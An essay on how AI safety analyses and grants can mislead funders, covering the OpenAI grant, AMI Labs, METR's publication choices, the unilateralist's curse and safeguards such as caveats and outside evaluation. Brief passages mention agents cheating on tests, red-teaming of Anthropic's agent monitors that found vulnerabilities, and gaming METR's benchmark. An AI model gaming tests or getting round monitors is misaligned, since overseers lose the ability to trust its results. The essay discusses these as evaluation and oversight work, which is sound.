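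A lack of evidence is no reason to refuse a research grant, since research could provide the evidence, but it is a much better reason to hesitate over a worldwide monopoly whose success partly depends on what that research finds. A government could test the most doubtful part of the plan by paying several teams to attempt provably safe systems at today's level of ability, which would cost little compared with the monopoly.

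### A $30 million seat at OpenAI

A grant can turn out badly without anyone having misled the funder. Suppose a foundation puts $30 million into a project that has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion worth of good. The expected benefit is $100 million, so the grant may be sensible even though the project will probably fail. If the real chance is 1%, the expected benefit is only $10 million, which is less than the grant. The applicant misled the foundation if they knew this and hid it, but if neither side could have known, it was an honest mistake. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what the funder knew when it decided, and there is an unusually good record of this for one famous grant.

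In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much early work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The money was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he was to oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

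Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the case for the grant "hinges on" what the foundation expected from the partnership, mainly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, more than on the money itself. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also expected the partnership to give safety research more legitimacy and to help the foundation get to know leading researchers.

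The funder justified the size of the grant partly with a forecast. If AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks. The forecast has held up well.

OpenAI does not seem to have hidden what it was doing. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's current work was on advancing the state of the art. It also wrote that the two had disagreed in the past, because OpenAI at first stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement but said new ones would not surprise it. This evidence suggests that it made an informed decision to fund OpenAI despite the uncertainty.

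Open Philanthropy's judgement of the people involved is harder to assess. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us" in an account that OpenAI staff reviewed before publication. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the foundation better information than most funders have, but they also made it harder to be sceptical. Because it disclosed them, readers could decide how far to discount its judgement.

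The grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. Later the same year, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017), one-eighth of what OpenAI received. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as more than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

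Hoffman argued that the money from Open Philanthropy's grant mattered little to OpenAI, so OpenAI must instead have gained the foundation's endorsement of it as a safety venture. If so, the grant could mislead people not involved in the decision. Open Philanthropy knew it was buying influence over an organisation that mostly advanced AI, but a researcher choosing an employer, or a smaller donor, might have seen only that a leading funder of AI safety had given OpenAI its largest grant in the area.

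Open Philanthropy planned to ask at the end of the three years whether OpenAI was a significant positive force and whether its own involvement was tangibly helping. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). One commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that it is hard to establish what any board member changed, but credited Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them.

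The commenter also rejected the idea that the grant had brought OpenAI into existence, and OpenAI was indeed founded in 2015, before the grant. Someone in the discussion recalled that Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation and did not seem to need the deal. If that is right, the grant did little to speed OpenAI up, but Open Philanthropy also had little bargaining power, because OpenAI could have done without the grant.

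OpenAI later became a leader in a dangerous race, but that alone doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's grant to the company was a mistake. Critics need to compare what happened with what would have happened with somewhat less money, a different board member in place of Holden Karnofsky, and no endorsement from Open Philanthropy. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the grant's defenders have the same problem when they credit Karnofsky with making the company more careful.

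### A billion dollars for "controllable and safe" AI

Investors face similar claims from companies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The start-up was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) promises systems that can reason and plan and that "are controllable and safe". In Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, LeCun calls them "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models.

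AMI Labs wants to build world models, which learn from video and other sensor data how situations change and what an action will lead to. Before acting, a system would predict the results of several plans and choose one that completes the task "subject to safety guardrails", as AMI Labs puts it. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said it might be dangerous to choose actions without being able to predict their consequences. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted systems that are safe by design with language models, which developers try to make safe by further training.

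An explicit check on every plan would be valuable, but it is only as good as the predictions it relies on. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful ways to do a task quickly, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of them are harmless. Ten harmful plans then pass the check, and if they look quicker than any harmless plan, the system will choose one of them. A guardrail that stops 99% of harmful plans can therefore fail every time on some tasks, because the planner picks the best-looking plan that passes. People also have to write rules that cover all the harm they care about.

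Research from LeCun's group shows how much depends on accurate prediction. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a paper in which he, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved that one such architecture can, under certain conditions, recover the hidden state of the world, such as an object's position and speed. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when its training data covered the possible positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, which kept to a narrow range of positions, R² never exceeded 0.5.

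This is a problem for the safety argument, because an agent at work mostly collects data of the second kind. A second paper from the group, also from May, found that current models are brittle. Both papers are about how well models represent the world, and neither tests whether a finished agent obeys its guardrails. They also appeared two months after the funding round, so the investors could not have relied on them.

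A funder also needs to know what LeCun means by "safe". AMI Labs names industrial control, robotics and healthcare as areas where reliability counts. Forlini reports that LeCun is not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on badly designed containment and thinks such incidents are entirely preventable. A funder worried about losing control of superintelligence would be wrong to treat his safety claim as an answer to that worry, even if his robots turn out to be very dependable.

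There is little sign that investors made this mistake. Denis Barrier runs one of the firms that led the round. In Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), he says he invested because he trusted the chief executive, whose previous company he had backed, and because of the founders' scientific vision. He expects systems that reason about cause and effect to work in the physical world, and he does not mention safety. Jeff Bezos's investment office also helped lead the round, and Bezos backed Flourish, whose brain-inspired AI came without a safety argument. This looks more like a search for an alternative to language models than for safer AI.

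Investors do not always publish their real reasons, and some of the others may have cared about safety. It is also much too early to say whether the bet will fail. But Cathay Innovation's *Our Portfolio* already repeats AMI Labs' promise, "controllable and safe", as a plain description of what the company is building, and another funder could easily mistake this for the investor's own finding.

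## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

The most drastic safeguard against misuse is to keep a finding private. Cathay Innovation could repeat AMI Labs' promise of "controllable and safe" AI only because AMI Labs had published it. In 2023 one group of AI safety researchers kept part of its work private and explained why.

### Keeping findings back

That summer ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, published its tests of language model agents on realistic tasks, including a simulated phishing attack. In a companion note, "Managing risks of our own work", the team said it had removed its agents' complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. Researchers working on safety evaluations could ask for more, and the team planned to share some of the material with AI labs and policymakers.

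ARC Evals withheld this material even though its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk and do relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities. It chose caution "for the time being" because some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, there had been little public debate, and its own analysis was at an early stage. It said it might publish more later.

AutoGPT's creator told ARC Evals that he was inspired by a description of its tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. This is a rare documented case in which safety research helped to start a capability project. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since LangChain's developers had already done so independently.

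Redaction might not have helped in this case, because a short description was enough to give AutoGPT's author the idea. Hobbhahn and Räuker relay a similar claim about GPT-3 from EleutherAI, a group that wanted to release an open model like it. EleutherAI held that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper, mostly by showing that such a model was feasible. Nobody measured that percentage, but the reasoning also applies to agents. ARC Evals' plan to share material with AI labs weakened the safeguard further, since the labs could make the most use of that material.

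### What does publishing cost?

Christiano wanted the team to publish more. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that sharing information about AI capabilities did 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. He expected less harm from acceleration because people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the people who learn from published tests are mostly outsiders.

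He also doubted that any one publication makes much difference to innovations such as agents, which several people tend to discover independently. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already argued against this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). In an earlier essay, Christiano had discussed training models on human feedback and argued that others would have done it anyway. Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so obvious ideas can go unused for some time. It added that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the accelerations would add up.

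Both sides cited the history of chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it reason in writing. Conjecture wrote that for a few years only a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick, and that this drastically slowed progress. According to Christiano, people found it several times within two months of GPT-3's release, but it spread slowly because few had access to the model and the trick did not yet work very well. Staying silent about a technique can delay progress by years if Conjecture is right, but by very little if Christiano is, because the trick would have spread once models improved.

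Conjecture also argued, less convincingly, that a small early boost to exponential growth has large effects later. If capability doubles every year and a publication raises it by 5%, every later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner (log₂ 1.05 ≈ 0.07 years), whether the boost comes early or late. An early boost brings milestones forward more than a late one only if it also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investment.

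Conjecture's best argument was that companies and investors reward people for finding reasons to advance AI, so people will find such reasons more often than is warranted. It therefore wanted a much higher standard of proof for them. That standard seems right for work meant to make AI more capable, but it is harder to apply to measurements. As Christiano pointed out, keeping the public ignorant could also be catastrophic, so neither publishing measurements nor withholding them is safe by default.

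METR's time-horizon research later raised the same question. Someone at METR defended the research by arguing that if it mainly sped up AI development, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents. The absence of such requests is some evidence that the harm is small, but an investor can act on a METR graph without contacting METR.

### When one optimist is enough

ARC Evals also considered whether fuller publication would be "unduly unilateralist", and guessed that it would not, because most people with a stake in the matter would approve. The idea comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The problem can arise when several researchers have made the same discovery, and each will publish it if they think publication would do more good than harm. They all want what is best for everyone, but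 their estimates contain random errors. If publication would in fact be harmful, the discovery will still be released if even one researcher is too optimistic.

If each of *N* researchers has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one example, the harm from making a discovery public is as large as the typical error in researchers' estimates of it (one standard deviation). The discovery then becomes public about 16% of the time with one researcher, 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

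Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. Such people can share their reasoning, defer to the group, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. For example, if publication initially seemed as likely to help as to harm, each of four researchers should publish only when the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates.

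The curse can also block publication that would do good. Suppose each of five reviewers can veto a publication that would do as much good as the one in the example did harm. At least one will wrongly object 58% of the time. ARC Evals treated objections almost as vetoes when it held back because a minority objected, even though it thought a majority was in favour. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a majority vote among the five would be wrong only about 3% of the time, whether publication was helpful or harmful. But AI safety researchers read much the same things, so a majority of them can easily be wrong together.

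The historical evidence for conformity is mixed. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat. But other scientists were making the same discovery, so his silence would probably not have kept it secret for long. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

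Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a researcher can publish a secret later but cannot take a publication back. They recommend that AI labs set up boards to review catastrophic risks, fill in a questionnaire before publishing and store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. These proposals suit a new training method better than a comparison of development paths. Anyone can use public material to argue that agents are safer than larger models, so one author's silence achieves little. Waiting can also be irreversible in practice, because a warning is of little use after the decision it was meant to inform.

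### When rivals can see each other

Published measurements can also tell competitors how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of when this is dangerous.

Two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Extra safety lowers its performance in the race by the same amount. A disaster hurts both states equally. The first state wins with probability

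1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance levels, capability minus safety. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead determines who wins.

Suppose the states are equally capable, both start at full safety, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, so each state's expected payoff is 0.5. If one state cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. With *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. With *m* = 20, its chance of winning rises to 98%, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.79. Two states that learn they are equally capable therefore have no reason to cut safety when *m* = 1, but a strong reason when *m* = 20.

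Information can also make a race less intense, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. They cite Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

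Decisiveness, meaning how little luck affects who wins, is easy to confuse with the size of the prize. Someone can believe that the first superintelligence will dominate the world and still think that luck will largely decide who builds it. The model supports openness when luck matters a lot, which is more likely early in a technology's development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect higher decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as recent language models arguably are.

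In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to change their views too much because of any single model, including theirs. Their model concerns information about how strong a rival is, but a published test can also give both rivals a new idea, as ARC Evals' test did. The model's result therefore has some bearing on METR's measurements and very little on arguments like the one in Bostrom's timing paper.

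### What METR publishes now

METR has become more open since 2023, when complete transcripts were at the top of its list of redactions. In August 2026, it gave published transcripts and evaluation results as examples of its least sensitive data (METR, 2026). It also publishes summaries of its tests of new models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the results of attempts to get past companies' monitoring systems, and rough research notes.

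Much of what METR still withholds concerns AI companies' unreleased models. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its outputs, and new staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. These rules protect the access that companies give METR, whereas its 2023 redactions were meant to avoid helping people build agents.

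Organizations that keep findings secret also need to protect them from theft. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators have another good reason to withhold some details. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which contained the time horizons of the leading models of 2025, and the topic of every task is public. A company could train its model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and raise the model's time horizon without making it much better at anything else.

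METR's greater openness does not prove that its caution in 2023 was a mistake. Companies now sell agents and know a lot about building them, so they would probably learn little today from a transcript that might have taught them something then. Others have begun to question the benefits of measuring general capabilities. *Measuring is not enough anymore* uses METR as its main example and asks whether such measurement reduces existential risk as well as other work would. If it does not, Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 is too high even if he was right about the downsides.

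### Safeguards in the writing

Researchers who publish can still make their work harder to misuse. After a surprising study of how AI affected experienced programmers, METR (2025) said it aimed to minimise predictable misinterpretations without distorting the results to fit its own worldview. This aim is sensible but general. The safeguards below are more specific. AI researchers have proposed one and often use another, and the other three follow from what went wrong in the cases of Christiano, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, and the Reactor Safety Study.

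Ren and colleagues proposed that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report how closely its scores track general capability. This would help a funder who cannot tell whether a project improves safety or just produces a more capable model. Reporting this is easy for a benchmark that has already been run on many models, but a small team with a new benchmark would have to run it on dozens of models first. Even then, the team could pick the scoring rule that makes the correlation with capability look lowest.

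Many authors already say that their analysis is not an endorsement, as Bostrom did in his timing paper and Hadshar and Lintz did when they reconstructed OpenAI's case for speed. A disclaimer takes only a sentence, but Clark and Marginal Revolution left Bostrom's out when they passed on his findings. A disclaimer in the abstract would at least have reached Marginal Revolution's readers.

Authors should also say what they are holding fixed. Christiano did this, but his condition did not stop Stein-Perlman from using the remark in a discussion of which systems people should boost. It would have been safer to say in the same sentence what the comparison leaves open: at equal capability, agents are safer than larger models, but building better agents makes the world safer only if they replace larger models. That sentence, quoted in full, is hard to use as an argument for faster development. It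 is also less memorable, which is a drawback for an author who wants people to read the work.

A comparison of two designs should also give their absolute risks. A design that is "half as dangerous" as another might lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, or from 0.2% to 0.1%. A government could reasonably accept a 0.1% risk and refuse a 10% one. Starr's division of roles, in which experts estimate a risk and society decides whether to accept it, depends on people having this information.

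But absolute risks are the hardest to estimate. The NRC stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's figure for total risk and still let its staff use the study to compare designs. If an author of an AI safety analysis has no defensible number, saying that even the safer design may be too dangerous to build is better than inventing a number.

Finally, authors can name the results that would overturn their conclusion. Christiano's forecast about reward hacking was too vague for METR's tests to settle. He could have specified a job and a rate of cheating to test the forecast against. Funders would then know when to reconsider a grant. But an author who does this risks looking foolish, and a company might train its models to stay just below the published threshold.

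### Do caveats survive?

None of this advice helps if readers ignore it. Kwa expected people hyping METR's results to drop the caveats whatever METR did. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also notes that later discussion often overlooked limitations stated in METR's paper. There seem to be no experiments on how AI safety findings spread, but psychologists and media researchers have studied how health news spreads.

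In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers have more cancer, a news story saying that wine causes cancer would be exaggerated.

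| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the press release did | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was thus already in text that universities had issued, usually with the scientists' approval. Sumner and colleagues also give the last comparison as an odds ratio of 56, which out of context could be misread as meaning that the news was 56 times as likely to exaggerate. It was about nine times as likely (86% against 9.6%).

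They found little evidence that exaggeration attracts more coverage. In each category, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to a news story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined caveats in 534 press releases from leading journals. When a press release warned that a correlation might not show a cause, 46% of the resulting news stories included a warning, compared with 10% when it did not. The caveats did not seem to deter journalists from covering the research. But only about one press release in seven contained one, and Sumner and colleagues warned that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often.

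Both studies were observational, so press officers and journalists might have independently exaggerated the same tempting but weak results. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They randomly assigned 312 unpublished press releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a harmless change of wording. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each belonged to.

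They compared the results both by randomly assigned group, whether or not press offices had accepted the suggestions, and by what the press releases finally contained. The second comparison is closer to what journalists saw but loses the protection against bias that randomisation gives.

| Share of news stories with | By random group: suggestion made / not made | By final text: present / absent in press release |
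|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claims that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement or caveat about cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the small difference in headlines was statistically significant. The trial could not have detected much more, because many control press releases already used cautious language and press offices rejected many of the suggestions. About 40% of press releases contained a causality statement when Adams and colleagues had suggested one, compared with 17% when they had not. If a fifth of journalists copy such a statement and almost none add one themselves, that 23-point difference should raise the share of news stories with one by about five points (0.2 × 23). The trial found a five-point difference, which is consistent with this rough estimate, though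 the trial was too small to rule out chance.

Neither comparison found a clear loss of news coverage. Press releases that contained a causality statement received coverage more often than those without one (66% against 52%), though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Even in the favourable comparison, four out of five news stories dropped the separate caveat, while two thirds kept main claims that matched the evidence. A condition in a safety analysis therefore seems much more likely to reach readers if it is in the main sentence than if it is stated separately. This is a further reason for METR to put "software tasks" and "half the time" in its headline.

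Findings about AI are often retold several times. If each person who retells a finding keeps a separate caveat 20% of the time, fewer than 1% of versions still have it after three retellings (0.2³ = 0.008). A condition in the main claim, kept 67% of the time, would still be in about 30%. These estimates assume that later writers behave like the journalists in the trial, and people who argue on social media are probably less careful.

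The results may not carry over for other reasons too. The health caveats were simple and familiar, and journalists had little to gain from dropping them. A phrase such as "from the standpoint of people who already exist" is harder to summarise, and an investor or executive may prefer the finding without it. Bloggers and newsletter writers also work directly from papers instead of press releases. Still, Marginal Revolution repeated what was in Bostrom's abstract and left out the rest of the paper, much as a journalist does with a press release.

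The health studies also measured what journalists wrote, but not what readers then did. Adams and colleagues cite research in which caveats made researchers seem less confident without making readers less interested, but they acknowledge that it is hard to know how much public health would improve if news were more accurate. The effect of more accurate reporting on a funder's or government's decision about AI is at least as uncertain.

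Authors seem able to change their habits. In the trial's draft press releases about observational studies, over 30% already contained a caveat about causation, up from under 10% two or three years earlier. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) also report a decline in exaggeration after researchers had drawn attention to it, in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. However, the press offices in the trial had volunteered and knew they were being observed.

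### Checks by other people

Authors are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest, so some safeguards have to come from outside. None of the first three below has been tested on AI safety analyses, and the case for each is based on what happened in other fields.

Analysts can easily disclose who pays for their work and what they stand to gain from it. Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI, which let readers discount its praise for OpenAI's leaders. But readers cannot tell from a disclosure how much to discount a claim. Disclosure can also give people an excuse to dismiss a sound argument, as when someone rejects Aschenbrenner's forecasts only because he runs an AI fund.

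Review by advocates of a rival approach is better supported by evidence. When past critics and defenders of the Reactor Safety Study reviewed it together, they could endorse its method and fault its error margins with more credibility than either side would have had alone. An analysis that favours brain emulation could go to someone who works on language models, and to someone who thinks emulation research is harmful. The unilateralist's curse suggests giving such reviewers space to publish their objections but no veto. The main drawback is the time reviewers must spend. Review can also come late, as in the nuclear case, where it came three years after the summary had reached the public.

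Staged grants limit how much funders lose when an analysis turns out to be wrong. Suppose a project costs $30 million and has a 10% chance of working, and a first stage costing $5 million would reveal whether it does. A funder who stops after a failed first stage will spend $7.5 million on average (5 + 0.1 × 25) instead of $30 million. Real first stages reveal less. Staged grants also favour projects that produce quick, visible results, which in AI often means more capable models. And if a half-finished project does harm, as critics of brain emulation research fear, stopping early saves money but doesn't undo the harm.

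Outside evaluators can test companies' claims directly, and at least one, METR, has gained more freedom to publish its findings. METR has asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to reveal what it found. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, the participating companies had no right to approve publication. METR cautioned that the report came from a pilot it had not designed to provide robust accountability.

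Outside evaluators do find vulnerabilities when they are given access. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's proposed redactions to a risk report. This kind of review is a useful compromise between secrecy and openness, because someone outside the company can judge whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

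AI companies have promised independent evaluators more access. In September, Anthropic committed to letting them work inside the company, and a White House accord encouraged similar steps. The value of these promises depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish over the company's objections. A law could settle those questions for every developer, whereas a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so funding may now constrain evaluators less than access does.

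A good audit of a single company can establish that today's agents cheat on tests, but it cannot show whether building agents faster would make the world safer, because that depends on how the company's competitors respond.

The table sets out what each safeguard is for, what it costs and how good the evidence is.

| Safeguard | Effect it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding details | Helping others build faster | Outsiders cannot check the work | Weak: AutoGPT's author needed only a description |
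| Consulting others before publishing | One optimist releasing something harmful | Delay, and good work blocked if everyone has a veto | A simple model and mixed history |
| Stating what the author holds fixed | "Safer" becoming "faster" | Less memorable claims | Indirect: main claims often survive in health news |
| Giving absolute risk | Mistaking "safer" for "safe" | The number may be badly wrong | The reactor case supports both using and distrusting it |
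| Naming results that would overturn the conclusion | Reliance on outdated findings | Embarrassment, and thresholds that companies can game | Untested |
| Disclaiming endorsement | Readers taking analysis for advice | Almost none | Weak: readers lost Bostrom's disclaimer |
| Reporting correlation with capability | Money going to mislabelled work | Tests on many models | Good at exposing the problem, untested on grants |
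| Disclosing funding | Misplaced trust | Sound arguments dismissed | Little beyond single cases |
| Review by rivals | Overconfidence and error | Reviewers' time | One good precedent, in nuclear power |
| Staged grants | Money staying with a failed approach | Pressure for quick results | Untested here |
| Outside evaluation | Unchecked safety claims | Dependence on companies for access | METR found real flaws |
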